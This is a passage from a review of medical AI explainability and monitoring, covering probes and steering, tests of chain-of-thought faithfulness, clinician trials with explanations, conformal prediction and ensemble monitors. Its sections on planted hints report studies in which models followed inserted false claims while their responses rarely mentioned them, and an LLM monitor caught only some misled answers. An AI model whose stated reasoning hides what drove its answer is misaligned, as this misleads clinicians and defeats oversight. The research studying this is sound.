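| Sparse autoencoder (Qwen) | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 | 0 fixed, 0 lost |
| Activation patching (Qwen) | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 | None reported |
| Truthfulness vector (Qwen) | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 | Not run at this strength |

Concept steering did no better than changing random concepts when it turned the hazard concepts off. The truthfulness vector had a real effect. At half the strength shown in the table, it fixed ten more cases than it broke, while a random direction fixed three and broke nine. But the vector came from the same 144 hazards used to test it, so it might do worse on new ones. The comparison also leaves out benign cases, where a push towards "hazard" could cause false alarms.

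The zeros for the sparse autoencoder are weak evidence against the technique. Basu and colleagues think that later layers compensated for the change, but an intervention that never took effect would give the same result, and they report no test that rules this out. Their autoencoder was also barely sparse, with 1,455 features active per token. *PSF-Med* (2026), which studies why rewording a question changes a medical model's answer, uses one with about 77 active.

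### Testing the 53-point gap

Basu and colleagues describe a 53-percentage-point gap between what Qwen knows and what it does. They get this figure by subtracting the sensitivity of its answers, 0.451, from the probe's AUROC, 0.982. Sensitivity depends on a threshold and ignores false alarms, so the subtraction has no clear meaning. The AUROC of a yes/no answer is the average of its sensitivity and specificity, which for Qwen is

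(0.451 + 0.844) / 2 ≈ 0.65.

On that basis, the gap is 33 points. The gap in accuracy is 26 points, since the probe was right about 96% of the cases and Qwen about 70%.

Part of the remaining gap comes from how the researchers scored the answers. A program searched each answer for phrases such as "call 911" or "call your doctor". The prompt presented the message as shared by a care coordinator, so Qwen often wrote phrases such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider", which the program missed. With a refined version of the program, Qwen's measured sensitivity rose to 73% and the number of missed hazards fell from 79 to 39. About half of the errors that the researchers tried to repair may therefore have been correct answers that the first program didn't recognize. Steering could also have appeared to fix some of them by changing only the wording.

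The probe's score is also hard to interpret because the hazards and benign cases mostly came from different sources. A physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazards, while 188 of the 256 benign cases were real messages from Medicaid patients. A rule that called every physician-written case a hazard would have a sensitivity of 92%, a specificity of 73% and an AUROC of about 0.83, well above the AUROC of Qwen's own answers.

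The probe must have done more than recognise the source. The data contain 144 × 256 = 36,864 pairs of one hazard and one benign case, so an AUROC of 0.982 means that the probe misranked about 660 pairs. Even if all these errors fell among the 8,976 pairs in which a physician wrote both cases, the probe would have ranked about 93% of those pairs correctly. But only 2,256 pairs consist of two real messages, and if all the errors fell there, the AUROC on real messages would be about 0.71. The overall score therefore does not establish how well the probe works on the kind of text a clinic receives.

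It is also unclear whether the probe detected medical knowledge. Its AUROC was already 0.964 at the first layer, where the network has done little to combine the words. A classifier that only counted words might have done nearly as well, but Basu and colleagues do not report results for one.

The better-supported finding is that these methods repaired few errors in two small models. *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless cites the 53-point figure, and argues that permission to deploy a model should not depend solely on evidence about its internals. That argument does not depend on the figure, since a well-understood model can still be used on the wrong patients or without monitoring.

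### Probes on medical exam questions

Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, also found that a kind of error could be partly identified from a model's internals but not reliably corrected by steering them. The errors were wrong answers that Llama-3.1-8B sometimes gave after long reasoning, on questions it usually answered correctly. A probe distinguished these errors from others with 71.6% accuracy, only five points better than always guessing the more common kind. None of the 29 steering set-ups Liu tried on 1,273 exam questions reliably improved accuracy. The same code did change how often the model refused requests, so a broken intervention is unlikely to explain the failure.

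A probe was more useful for deciding when to withhold an answer. Accuracy rose by 5.5 points to 72.3% when the model answered only the 60% of questions that a correctness probe scored highest. But simpler methods did about as well. The model's stated confidence predicted its errors slightly better than the probe did, with an AUROC of 0.635 against 0.610. Taking the most common of ten answers to each question gave 72.7% accuracy without skipping any, though it took ten times as much computation.

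Probes can also depend heavily on the data used to train them. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, trained probes on four small models to recognise correct answers to questions from one medical exam collection. The average AUROC was 0.775, but it fell by about 0.10 when they rewrote the questions in other styles, by 0.12 on a second collection and by 0.21 on a third. Converting the third collection's questions to the original format did not help. This makes the mixture of sources in Basu and colleagues' data more worrying, because a probe can pick up how a dataset was made as well as its medical content.

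Other researchers are trying more targeted uses of sparse autoencoders. *Universal Boosts, Specific Suppressors* (2026) selects features by the type of error they control in generated medical reports. *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) uses features during training to make a risk model ignore meaningless documentation habits. In both cases, someone still has to measure whether the changed model makes fewer mistakes.

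### Whether the written reasoning drives the answer

Many language models write a chain of thought, a series of steps leading to the answer, which can be read without access to the model's activations. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, argue that a chain of thought explains an answer only if the answer depends on the steps and the steps include every important cause. They used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 papers on chain of thought from 2024 and 2025. Of the 35 on medical AI, 14 made central claims that would fail if the written reasoning did not reflect the model's computation.

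One way to test whether an explanation is faithful is to change a fact in the question and compare the effect on the answer with the importance the explanation gives that fact. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) applied this test to 30 medical exam questions. GPT-3.5's explanations received a moderate faithfulness score of 0.50, but the 90% interval, from 0.18 to 0.77, is too wide to support a firm conclusion.

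In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro to quote the part of the question that supported each step of their reasoning. The researchers then deleted one quoted passage at a time and asked again. Only about 10% of the deletions changed the answer, which they take as a sign that the stated steps often did not determine it. However, a sound diagnosis usually rests on several findings and should often stay the same when one is removed.

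Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*. They changed clinical details in questions from four medical benchmarks, for example by reversing the severity of a condition, negating a symptom or changing the patient's age. Across 11 models, the written reasoning did not mention the change and the answer stayed the same in 72.9% of cases. When they changed "acute mountain sickness" to "chronic", Llama-3.1-8B still discussed the acute form and recommended the same drug.

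The 72.9% is not an error rate, because keeping the original answer was usually reasonable. Two clinicians reviewed 197 altered questions and found that the original answer remained defensible in 98.5% of them. Good reasoning may also leave out a change of age that is irrelevant to the question.

In other tests, whose results are harder to dismiss, Xu and colleagues deleted, reordered or altered steps in the models' reasoning and had the models continue from the damaged version. Across 14 models, the median change in accuracy was about zero. Among the nine models tested without written reasoning, median accuracy was no lower than with it. However, the models could still see the question and may have solved it afresh, and most were small. The researchers call the reasoning "decorative", meaning that it does not determine the answer, but they do not claim that it gives a false account of what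 does.

### Planted hints

Another approach is to plant a known influence and check whether it appears in the model's explanation. Afolabi and colleagues added a line stating that a wrong option was correct, and the three models they tested chose that option 74–85% of the time. The hint appeared in 51% of Claude's explanations and almost never in those of the other two. Barez and colleagues cite the objection that such tests can overstate unfaithfulness, because an explanation may omit the hint but still describe other reasoning the model used. Even then, the omission matters to a doctor relying on the answer.

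The most informative experiment is in Linzmayer and Elhadad's *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (2026). They altered 8,627 questions by adding either fabricated clinical evidence for a wrong option or a bare assertion that the option was correct. They measured how often the models mentioned the addition in a subset of 1,153 questions.

| Model | Chose the wrong option: evidence | Chose the wrong option: assertion | Response mentioned evidence | Response mentioned assertion |
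|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-14B | 63% | 73% | 90% | 27% |
| OSS-120B | 43% | 62% | 46% | 7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 21% | 49% | 48% | 13% |

The bare assertion misled every model more often, and their responses mentioned it less often. An assertion attributed to an authority raised GPT-5.4's rate of choosing the wrong option by 71 points, while one attributed to the patient raised it by 4 points.

R1-14B and OSS-120B also show the full reasoning they write before the response. This reasoning mentioned the planted material 81–98% of the time, far more often than the responses did. The developers of leading commercial models withhold the full reasoning, so a hospital using one of these models sees only the less informative response.

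Reasoning can carry the influence of planted material without mentioning it, so a reader who looks only for a mention would miss the influence. Linzmayer and Elhadad took 40 examples of such reasoning from R1-14B, all ending in the planted answer. They cut each one short at various points, added the opening part to the original question without the planted material, and had the model finish it 30 times. The model typically chose the planted answer at least half the time once it had about 35% of the reasoning if the planted material was fabricated evidence, or about 72% if it was a bare assertion. The reasoning in these examples therefore did affect the answer, unlike most of the reasoning that Xu and colleagues damaged.

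Linzmayer and Elhadad also used a smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, as a monitor to detect misled answers. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of clean answers, it caught 78% of OSS-120B's misled answers from the full reasoning and 23% from the responses. It caught at most 32% from any model's responses. The 78% is probably optimistic, because the researchers wrote the monitor's instructions after studying the same data. Without those instructions, it caught 46%. If one answer in a hundred were misled, only about 14% of the monitor's alarms would be correct, even at the 78% detection rate.

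### Turning internal evidence into a test

A model's activations and written reasoning, like saliency maps, are most useful for suggesting what to test. Barez and colleagues describe how researchers traced the way Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. The model partly relied on memorised patterns for numbers of about that size, but when asked how it got the answer, it described adding digit by digit and carrying the one. Someone who knew about these patterns could look for sums on which they fail.

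The same approach works in a clinic. If an old diagnosis copied from note to note appears in a model's reasoning, a tester can delete that diagnosis from a sample of records and count how many recommendations change. If a probe can identify which hospital a record came from, the tester can compare error rates between hospitals. The tester still has to run such checks when nothing in the reasoning looks suspicious, because the models in these experiments often followed a planted answer without mentioning it.

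## Clinicians shown explanations, and the dispute over needing them

An explanation might help a doctor decide even if it misdescribes the model, and doctors might not read an accurate one. Researchers test whether explanations help by giving clinicians a model's advice on a set of cases, with and without explanations. The most informative experiments include advice that the researchers know is wrong, because a clinician who always agrees with the model will do well whenever it is right.

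### Heat maps from deliberately biased models

The best-known experiment involved 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, gave them descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure (a severe breathing problem), including symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, participants judged separately whether pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD, a long-term lung disease) were causes, since a patient could have more than one. Accuracy was the share of these judgements that were correct.

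Participants first saw two cases without AI as a baseline. The next six came with a model's estimates for the three diseases. The estimates came from a standard model for three of these cases and from deliberately biased models for the other three. A ninth case came with advice from an imaginary colleague. The researchers randomly assigned 226 participants to see the estimates with heat maps over the X-rays, and 231 to see the estimates alone.

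One biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the model's heat maps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs. Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023) reports that another model linked being overweight to heart failure, and its heat maps highlighted body fat. Jabbour told The Hospitalist, a medical news outlet, that the team considered these explanations obvious and expected participants to notice that something was wrong.

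Baseline accuracy was 73.0%. The table gives the change from that baseline in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Estimates alone | Estimates and heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With three judgements per patient, a loss of 11.3 points means about one extra error for every three patients. The Hospitalist reports that the loss came mainly from lower specificity, so clinicians were diagnosing diseases that patients did not have.

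Jabbour and colleagues estimate that the heat maps recovered 2.3 points of the loss, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2. The study can't rule out a useful benefit, but even at the top of that range, clinicians would have lost about four points with the biased models. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites the 9.1-point drop when discussing how explanations can do harm. That overstates the result, because the biased estimates caused the drop, which was larger without the heat maps.

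The experiment was an online survey with no real patients, and each participant saw only three cases with biased estimates. Someone who used the pneumonia model for months might notice that it flagged nearly everyone over 80, but the heat maps were supposed to make the fault visible without that experience.

A later experiment, which did not test explanations, confirmed that wrong predictions mislead clinicians. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025), 259 clinicians chose the right treatment 62% of the time without AI and 50% when they saw inaccurate predictions.

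### Experiments in which explanations helped

Explanations have improved average accuracy in some studies. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases from scans and short descriptions. They randomly assigned each radiologist to work alone or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4, which newer models have long since surpassed.

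| Output shown | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over working alone | Wrong diagnoses followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points | 30.6% |
| Five ranked diagnoses with short reasons | 65% (first choice) | 2.5 points | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30.4% |

The last column covers cases where both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helps doctors identify and correct the model's errors. Their figures give little support for this, because radiologists followed wrong diagnoses equally often with and without the reasoning.

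The advice itself also differed, because asking GPT-4 for its reasoning changed some of its diagnoses. Step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage on cases where all three outputs were equally right or wrong. However, the format could make less difference in those cases, and step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage in a separate analysis that adjusted for correctness.

Dermatologists gained less. Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, showed 76 dermatologists 16 images each, half melanomas and half harmless moles. The dermatologists first saw the images with a model's diagnosis, then saw them again with an explanation that named suspicious features and marked where they were. The average of their sensitivity and specificity rose from 79.9% to 82.7%. Thirty-four improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed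 the same. Seeing the images a second time may account for part of the gain, although the researchers cite evidence that doctors rarely recognise medical images they have seen before.

An earlier study of a similar system, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, found that explanations raised clinicians' trust by 17.5%. However, their average trust score was almost the same when the model was confident (6.95) as when it was not (6.96). The explanations did not make clinicians more careful when the model was unsure, which is when they need to be.

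Averages can also hide opposite effects on different people. In Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues' *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (2025), ten clinicians estimated the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. Their average error was 23.5 days without help and 15.7 days with a model's estimate. Adding explanations reduced it to 14.3 days, a change that could easily be due to chance. Six of the ten improved with explanations, by up to 7.1 days, and four got worse, by up to 4.6 days. Nothing the researchers recorded beforehand, including the clinicians' age and experience, predicted who would benefit.

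Other studies differ on whether experience affects how much clinicians gain from explanations. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) describes research by Gaube and colleagues in which less experienced clinicians gained most and experts showed no significant gain. Chanda and colleagues found no such relationship among their dermatologists.

The type of explanation may matter too. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 studies in which clinicians assessed explanations. In several of them, explanations based on similar cases or medical concepts were associated with better decisions. Methods that highlight parts of an image more often improved clinicians' opinion of the system, but their effects on decisions were less clear. The reviewers describe the evidence as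 methodologically fragile.

### Accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice

Explanations can raise average accuracy without making people any better at recognising errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations raised the share of correct advice that participants followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. The share of wrong advice that they overrode went from 40.0% to 37.7%, a difference that chance could explain. If the advice were right 80% of the time, the change in correct decisions would be

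0.8 × 4.7 − 0.2 × 2.3 ≈ 3.3 points.

The explanations would therefore appear helpful overall even though people had not got better at catching mistakes. An explanation can pass such a test more easily just by being persuasive when the model is more accurate.

Citations can have a similar effect. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 46 physicians using CORA, a system that looks up medical sources and cites them in its answers. The physicians first answered dermatology questions alone. They then saw CORA's answer and sources, judged whether the sources supported the answer, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

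The table shows what happened when CORA disagreed with a physician and one of the two was right.

| Situation | Physician saw no supporting source | Physician saw a supporting source |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right, physician wrong: switched to CORA's answer | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 93 of 121 (76.9%) |
| CORA wrong, physician right: kept own answer | 23 of 25 (92.0%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |

This does not prove that the citations caused the errors, because the researchers did not randomly vary them. A plausible wrong answer might have persuaded a physician by itself and also made its sources seem more supportive. The second row also includes only 48 cases. Still, it is worrying that physicians gave up a correct answer in 15 of the 23 cases where a source seemed to support a wrong one. They had read and judged the sources before deciding, which is the kind of checking citations are meant to encourage.

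### The case for validation and for readable models

In *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021), Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argue that current methods cannot reliably explain a model's output for an individual patient. They recommend rigorous internal and external validation as "a more direct means of achieving the goals often associated with explainability" (quoted by Nicolson and colleagues). They add that explaining how a model reached an answer gives no assurance that the answer is correct. One of the clinicians in the ultrasound study similarly wrote that proof of the algorithm's accuracy "is as much explanation as I need".

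In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, the philosopher Alex John London (2019) argues that medicine should judge opaque models by whether careful testing shows them to be accurate and reliable. Doctors judged aspirin this way, prescribing it for decades on good evidence that it was effective before anyone knew how it worked. Requiring an explanation could mean giving patients a less accurate model for the sake of a theory that may turn out to be wrong.

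Cynthia Rudin (2019), a computer scientist, agrees that post-hoc explanations are unreliable but draws a different conclusion. Her paper, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, recommends models that people can read directly, such as a short list of rules or a points score. Rudin argues that an explanation that matched an opaque model in every case could replace the model. Any other explanation must be wrong about the model in some cases, and the user cannot tell which.

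This argument proves less than it seems to, because an explanation can leave things out without being wrong about what it includes. A gradient, for example, is far simpler than the network but accurate for very small changes in the input. A stronger, practical objection is that popular methods often produce explanations that are wrong about what they include, as tests of faithfulness have shown.

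### The defence of post-hoc explanations

Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2026), in *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*, accept that post hoc explanations only approximate a model's reasoning and cannot reliably expose spurious correlations. They answer several objections and argue that the explanations can still be useful.

They answer the objection that an approximation cannot give real understanding by arguing that scientists learn from idealised models that are literally false. They cite an experiment by Wang and Yin in which explanations made people better at predicting how changing the inputs would change a model's output. They also point out that doctors rely on human experts' explanations, even though these often do not match how the experts reached their judgements.

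They reply to the objection that an explanation does not justify an output by arguing that it can form part of a justification. A doctor could combine the explanation with information about who built the system, how reliable it is and where it is known to fail. That seems right, but most of the justification then comes from the information about reliability.

They acknowledge that explanations can encourage over-reliance, but reply that human explanations do too. Developers could reduce the risk by making doctors record their own judgement before seeing the model's, or by making them wait thirty seconds for its advice. But the physicians using CORA had already recorded their own answers, and many still abandoned correct ones.

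Hatherley and colleagues' main evidence that explanations improve decisions is an experiment by Senoner and colleagues in which heat maps made radiologists 4.7 points more accurate at finding lung lesions. They quote a statement that experts with explanations were more likely both to follow correct predictions and to overrule wrong ones. However, Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, describe what appears to be the same experiment and report that participants with explanations overruled wrong outputs *less* often. The higher accuracy is not in dispute, but the conflicting reports about overruling errors matter because the defence relies on the study to show that explanations help people recognise errors. Hatherley and colleagues also do not discuss Jabbour and colleagues' experiment with biased models, the most direct evidence against that claim.

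### The open-box fallacy

Most of this dispute concerns explanations given to clinicians. Konrad and colleagues consider the more ambitious demand that researchers understand a model's internal workings before anyone may use it. They accept the "open-box principle" that such understanding is useful evidence and can reveal failures that tests miss. They use the term "open-box fallacy" for making that understanding the deciding condition for deployment.

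They argue that this understanding is unnecessary when people can check a model's outputs independently, and insufficient when nobody is responsible for the model's mistakes or patients cannot challenge its decisions.

Their main comparison is with surgeons. Hospitals decide whether to let a surgeon operate based on her training, examinations and supervised practice, without needing a theory of how she thinks. They then monitor her results and can withdraw her permission to operate.

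One weakness of the comparison is that a surgeon's examination results help predict how she will handle related cases, while a model's abilities can be very uneven. Konrad and colleagues recognise this, citing an experiment in which AI improved management consultants' work on many tasks but made them 19 percentage points less likely to solve one that was beyond the AI's abilities. They conclude that permission should cover a particular use in a particular setting, not a model in general.

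### What the explanation is for

Some of the disagreement disappears once the purpose of an explanation is clear. If it is meant to warn clinicians that a model is faulty, the evidence is discouraging. Participants in Jabbour and colleagues' study received unusually plain warnings, and their accuracy still fell by nine points. Ghassemi and colleagues and the defenders of post-hoc explanation both accept that current methods cannot reliably warn clinicians of a faulty model.

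Developers are in a better position than clinicians to use explanations, because they can examine many of them and then test their suspicions by changing the inputs. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model of deaths in intensive care in which a visit from a priest was a strong predictor. Anyone who learned this would know to test the model where priests visit less often. A busy doctor who sees one patient's explanation has no chance to compare explanations or run such tests.

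Experiments do not establish in general whether explanations help clinicians with individual cases. Explanations produced modest average gains in some studies and none in others, and where there were gains, there was little evidence that clinicians detected errors better. However, *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review, describes one study in which explanations improved clinicians' overall ability to agree with correct recommendations and reject incorrect ones. A hospital that wants this benefit would have to test the particular explanation with its own staff, using both correct and incorrect recommendations.

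Respect for patients is a separate reason for explanation, and experiments on diagnostic accuracy do not address it. A patient denied a treatment because of a risk score may be owed a reason even if the reason would not change the decision. Faithfulness matters a great deal here, because a patient who receives an unfaithful explanation may try to change something that has no effect on the score. Hatherley and colleagues give the example of a manager who rejects a proposal by citing a real shortage of money but actually fears for her own position. The stated reason is a good one, but finding the money would not change her decision.

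Konrad and colleagues argue that patients can challenge a decision without access to the model's internals. For instance, a hospital could tell a patient which change in the recorded data would have altered the result, and check this by rerunning the model. If that part of the record was wrong, the patient would have grounds for an appeal.

### Whether readable models lose accuracy

Rudin's proposal is harder to accept because readable models are not always as accurate as opaque ones, though they often come close on tables of patient data. Chang and colleagues trained their regression model to predict readmission or death on about 1.2 million hospital stays and tested it on about 400,000 later ones. Its AUROC was about 0.75, competitive with a neural network and with XGBoost, a widely used method that combines many decision trees. Some earlier readmission studies found a small advantage for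 opaque models, and others found none.

But a model can be readable in principle and still be too large to understand. Chang and colleagues' model has 3,143 inputs, and their weights vary between groups of patients, so nobody could keep the whole calculation in mind. Anyone can still look up how one input affects the prediction, which would expose a suspicious predictor such as a priest's visit.

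Images are harder because a single pixel has no medical meaning, so a readable model needs some intermediate concept. Chanda and colleagues' melanoma network used features that dermatologists recognise. On images from the same sources as its training data, it scored 86.5%, compared with 83.6% for a standard network. On images from an outside clinic, it scored 76.9%, compared with 77.1% for the standard network. This shows that a network can provide explanations without losing accuracy. However, the network does not fully meet Rudin's standard because it has separate outputs for the diagnosis and the features, so the features it outputs may not have determined the diagnosis.

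Clinicians may also fail to understand a model that was designed to be readable. Nicolson and colleagues used a network that estimates a fetus's age by comparing parts of its scan with parts of earlier scans. One participant found the explanations "very confusing" because the highlighted areas often seemed unrelated to the image.

### Whether a model is like a drug

London's comparison with drugs makes a persuasive case that good evidence of benefit can justify using something nobody fully understands. It is less clear how far that evidence applies beyond the place where researchers collected it. A drug's effect depends mainly on human biology, which changes little between hospitals. A model's accuracy can also depend on scanners, record-keeping and staff habits, as it did for the pneumonia model that recognised the hospital. A developer may also retrain a model and change its behaviour,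 whereas an aspirin tablet stays the same from year to year.

The difference is one of degree, since drugs also work differently in different patients. Doctors handle this partly by understanding mechanisms. If they know that the kidneys remove a drug, they can expect it to build up in someone with kidney failure, even if the original trial excluded such patients. A faithful explanation of a model could similarly help them predict where it is likely to fail. Current post-hoc methods are seldom reliable enough for that, so a hospital with different patients or equipment needs its own test results.

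The comparison with drugs also implies a higher standard than most clinical AI has met. Drug makers usually have to show in trials that a treatment benefits patients, whereas Abulibdeh and colleagues found such trials for very few authorised AI devices. London's argument supports using an opaque model once strong evidence shows that it works, but a good score on stored records is much weaker evidence than doctors expect for a drug.

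## Checks that run with each prediction

A radiologist needs to know whether to trust a model's output for a particular scan, but tests from before deployment describe only how the model behaves in general. A runtime monitor is a program that runs beside a deployed model and checks each output as it appears. *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems* (Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues, 2025) describes the monitor as taking a measurement from the running system, comparing it with a limit and returning a verdict. The correct answer is unknown at that moment, so the monitor has to measure a proxy for correctness, such as how unusual the input is or whether other models agree.

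The hospital decides in advance what should follow from each verdict.

| Response | What happens to the output | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | It goes through unchanged | The radiologist receives the model's reading of a scan |
| Flag | It goes through with a warning | The reading arrives marked as low confidence |
| Defer | A person decides without it | The scan joins the ordinary queue with no reading attached |
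| Block | The device does something else | An insulin pump withholds a dose |

Flagging a doubtful prediction still lets clinicians see it, and Jabbour and colleagues found that clinicians chose the right treatment less often after seeing wrong predictions. Deferring the case to staff avoids this problem but takes their time. Blocking the output helps only if the alternative is safe. For example, an insulin pump that stopped whenever its monitor's result was uncertain would harm patients who needed insulin.

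### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a model's output into a list of possible answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate. Suppose a model gives each of several diagnoses a probability, and the hospital will accept lists that omit the correct diagnosis for 10% of patients. The hospital needs calibration patients whose diagnoses it knows and whose records were not used to train the model. The steps below assume 999 such patients.

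1. For each calibration patient, compute a score equal to 1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct diagnosis. A high score means the model gave the right answer little weight.
2. Sort the 999 scores and take the 900th smallest as the cut-off. The position comes from (999 + 1) × 0.9 = 900.
3. For a new patient, score every possible diagnosis in the same way and list those at or below the cut-off. If the cut-off is 0.85, the list contains every diagnosis with a probability of at least 15%.

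The new patient's correct diagnosis also has a score, although nobody knows which score it is. If the new patient comes from the same source as the others, that score is equally likely to take any position among the 1,000 scores. In 900 of those positions it falls at or below the cut-off, so the list has a 90% probability of containing the correct diagnosis. This is true regardless of how the model works or how accurate it is, but a poor model produces longer lists.

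A monitor can pass an output when the list contains one diagnosis and defer when it contains several or none. But the 90% is an average over all patients, and it can hide a group for whom the lists are nearly useless. If one patient in ten belongs to a group with 50% coverage and the rest have 94.4%, the average is

0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 94.4% ≈ 90%.

The hospital can calibrate separately for each group. This needs at least nine calibration patients per group for a 90% guarantee, and many more for a useful cut-off. The hospital can do this only for groups it has recorded. For example, nobody had recorded which pneumothorax patients had chest drains until a radiologist noticed the pattern in the model's errors.

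The average also combines long and short lists, although a hospital would rely most on the short ones. Suppose 10% of all lists omit the correct diagnosis, 60% of patients get a single diagnosis, and the other 40% get longer lists that always include the correct one. All the errors then fall among the single diagnoses, so 10/60, or about 17%, of those are wrong. The outputs that the monitor passes would have a higher error rate than the hospital agreed to.

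The guarantee depends on exchangeability, the assumption that reordering the calibration patients and the new patient would not change the probability of the data. Distribution shift violates this assumption. If a new scanner produces noisier images and 25% of the correct diagnoses now score above the old cut-off, the lists omit the right answer for 25% of patients, and no one can tell this from the lists alone. Restoring the guarantee requires a new set of labelled patients from the new scanner.

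Researchers also apply conformal checks to actions. *Integrating Neural Differential Forecasting with Safe Reinforcement Learning for Blood Glucose Regulation* (2025) presents an insulin controller that runs such a check on every dose. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) note in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the formal guarantees of such methods often do not extend to a shift in the system under control. For insulin, that could mean a patient who responds differently from the patients in the calibration data.

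### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Another kind of monitor checks for the shift itself. In a common design, the developer stores the network's internal values for the training images, and the monitor measures how far each new image's values are from them. It flags an image if this distance is greater than the distance for, say, 99% of ordinary held-out images. This threshold sets the false alarm rate at about 1% for familiar images, but no one knows what share of unfamiliar images the monitor will catch until it is tested on them.

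Unfamiliar inputs are not always the ones a model gets wrong. A model may read images from a new camera well but miss a subtle fracture on an image from the usual one. A detector of unfamiliar inputs would not have helped with the pneumonia model that recognised the hospital, because an X-ray with Mount Sinai's usual marker looked just like the training data. If training made the network discard some property of the image, a distance based on the network's internal values cannot detect a change in that property.

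In devices that treat patients, an unfamiliar input may result from something a person did. *Detection of Deployment Operational Deviations for Safety and Security* (2026) considers an artificial pancreas whose user eats without telling the controller, so the pump gives no insulin for the meal. The aim is to detect the meal from sensor data.

Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues recommend testing each detector before relying on it, for instance by checking whether it flags artificially altered images. A detector that recognises added noise may still miss a change of scanner. They add that researchers do not yet fully understand how widely these methods work, and that the reported accuracy of many detectors of deliberate attacks is disputed.

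### Five models checking a sixth

Hospitals often cannot use a detector that needs a network's internal values, because makers of commercial products do not release them. The Ensembled Monitoring Model from Stanford, published in October 2025, needs only the product's answer. It runs five other networks that do the same job and counts how many agree with that answer.

Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, tested this kind of check on models that detect bleeding inside the skull on CT scans. They trained five networks of different designs on 18,370 scans from a public competition, then ran them alongside an FDA-cleared commercial product on 2,919 scans from their own hospital, 45% of which showed a bleed.

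| Commercial product's answer | All five networks agreed | At least one disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly reported a bleed | 632 | 151 |
| Wrongly reported a bleed | 21 | 39 |
| Correctly reported no bleed | 847 | 697 |
| Missed a bleed | 117 | 415 |

The product was wrong less often when all five networks agreed with it (8.5% of scans) than when at least one disagreed (35%). The counts also imply that it missed 532 of 1,315 bleeds, a sensitivity of about 60%, which left many errors for a monitor to catch.

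The most worrying cases are the 117 missed bleeds where every network agreed there was no bleed. For these patients, the monitor would signal more confidence in a wrong answer. Such joint failures make up 138 of the product's 592 errors, or 23%, and a monitor exists to catch errors. Stanford Medicine's *New AI Monitoring Method Helps Convey When to Trust AI Predictions* describes them as a small minority, 4% of cases, which is their share of all scans.

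Five extra networks give much less protection than they would if their errors were independent. All five missed 22% of the bleeds that the product missed. If each network missed 20% of bleeds independently of the others, all five would miss only about one bleed in 3,000. Some bleeds are so small or faint that every network misses them. The five networks also learned from the same scans, and Fang and colleagues do not know whether the product's maker used those scans too.

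Disagreement doesn't always trigger a warning. When the product reports a bleed, the monitor warns the radiologist to be less confident in the result if no more than two of the five networks agree. When the product reports no bleed, the monitor gives this warning only if none of the networks agree. Based on the researchers' figures for improved accuracy, these warnings would catch about a third of the wrongly reported bleeds and about a fifth of the missed ones.

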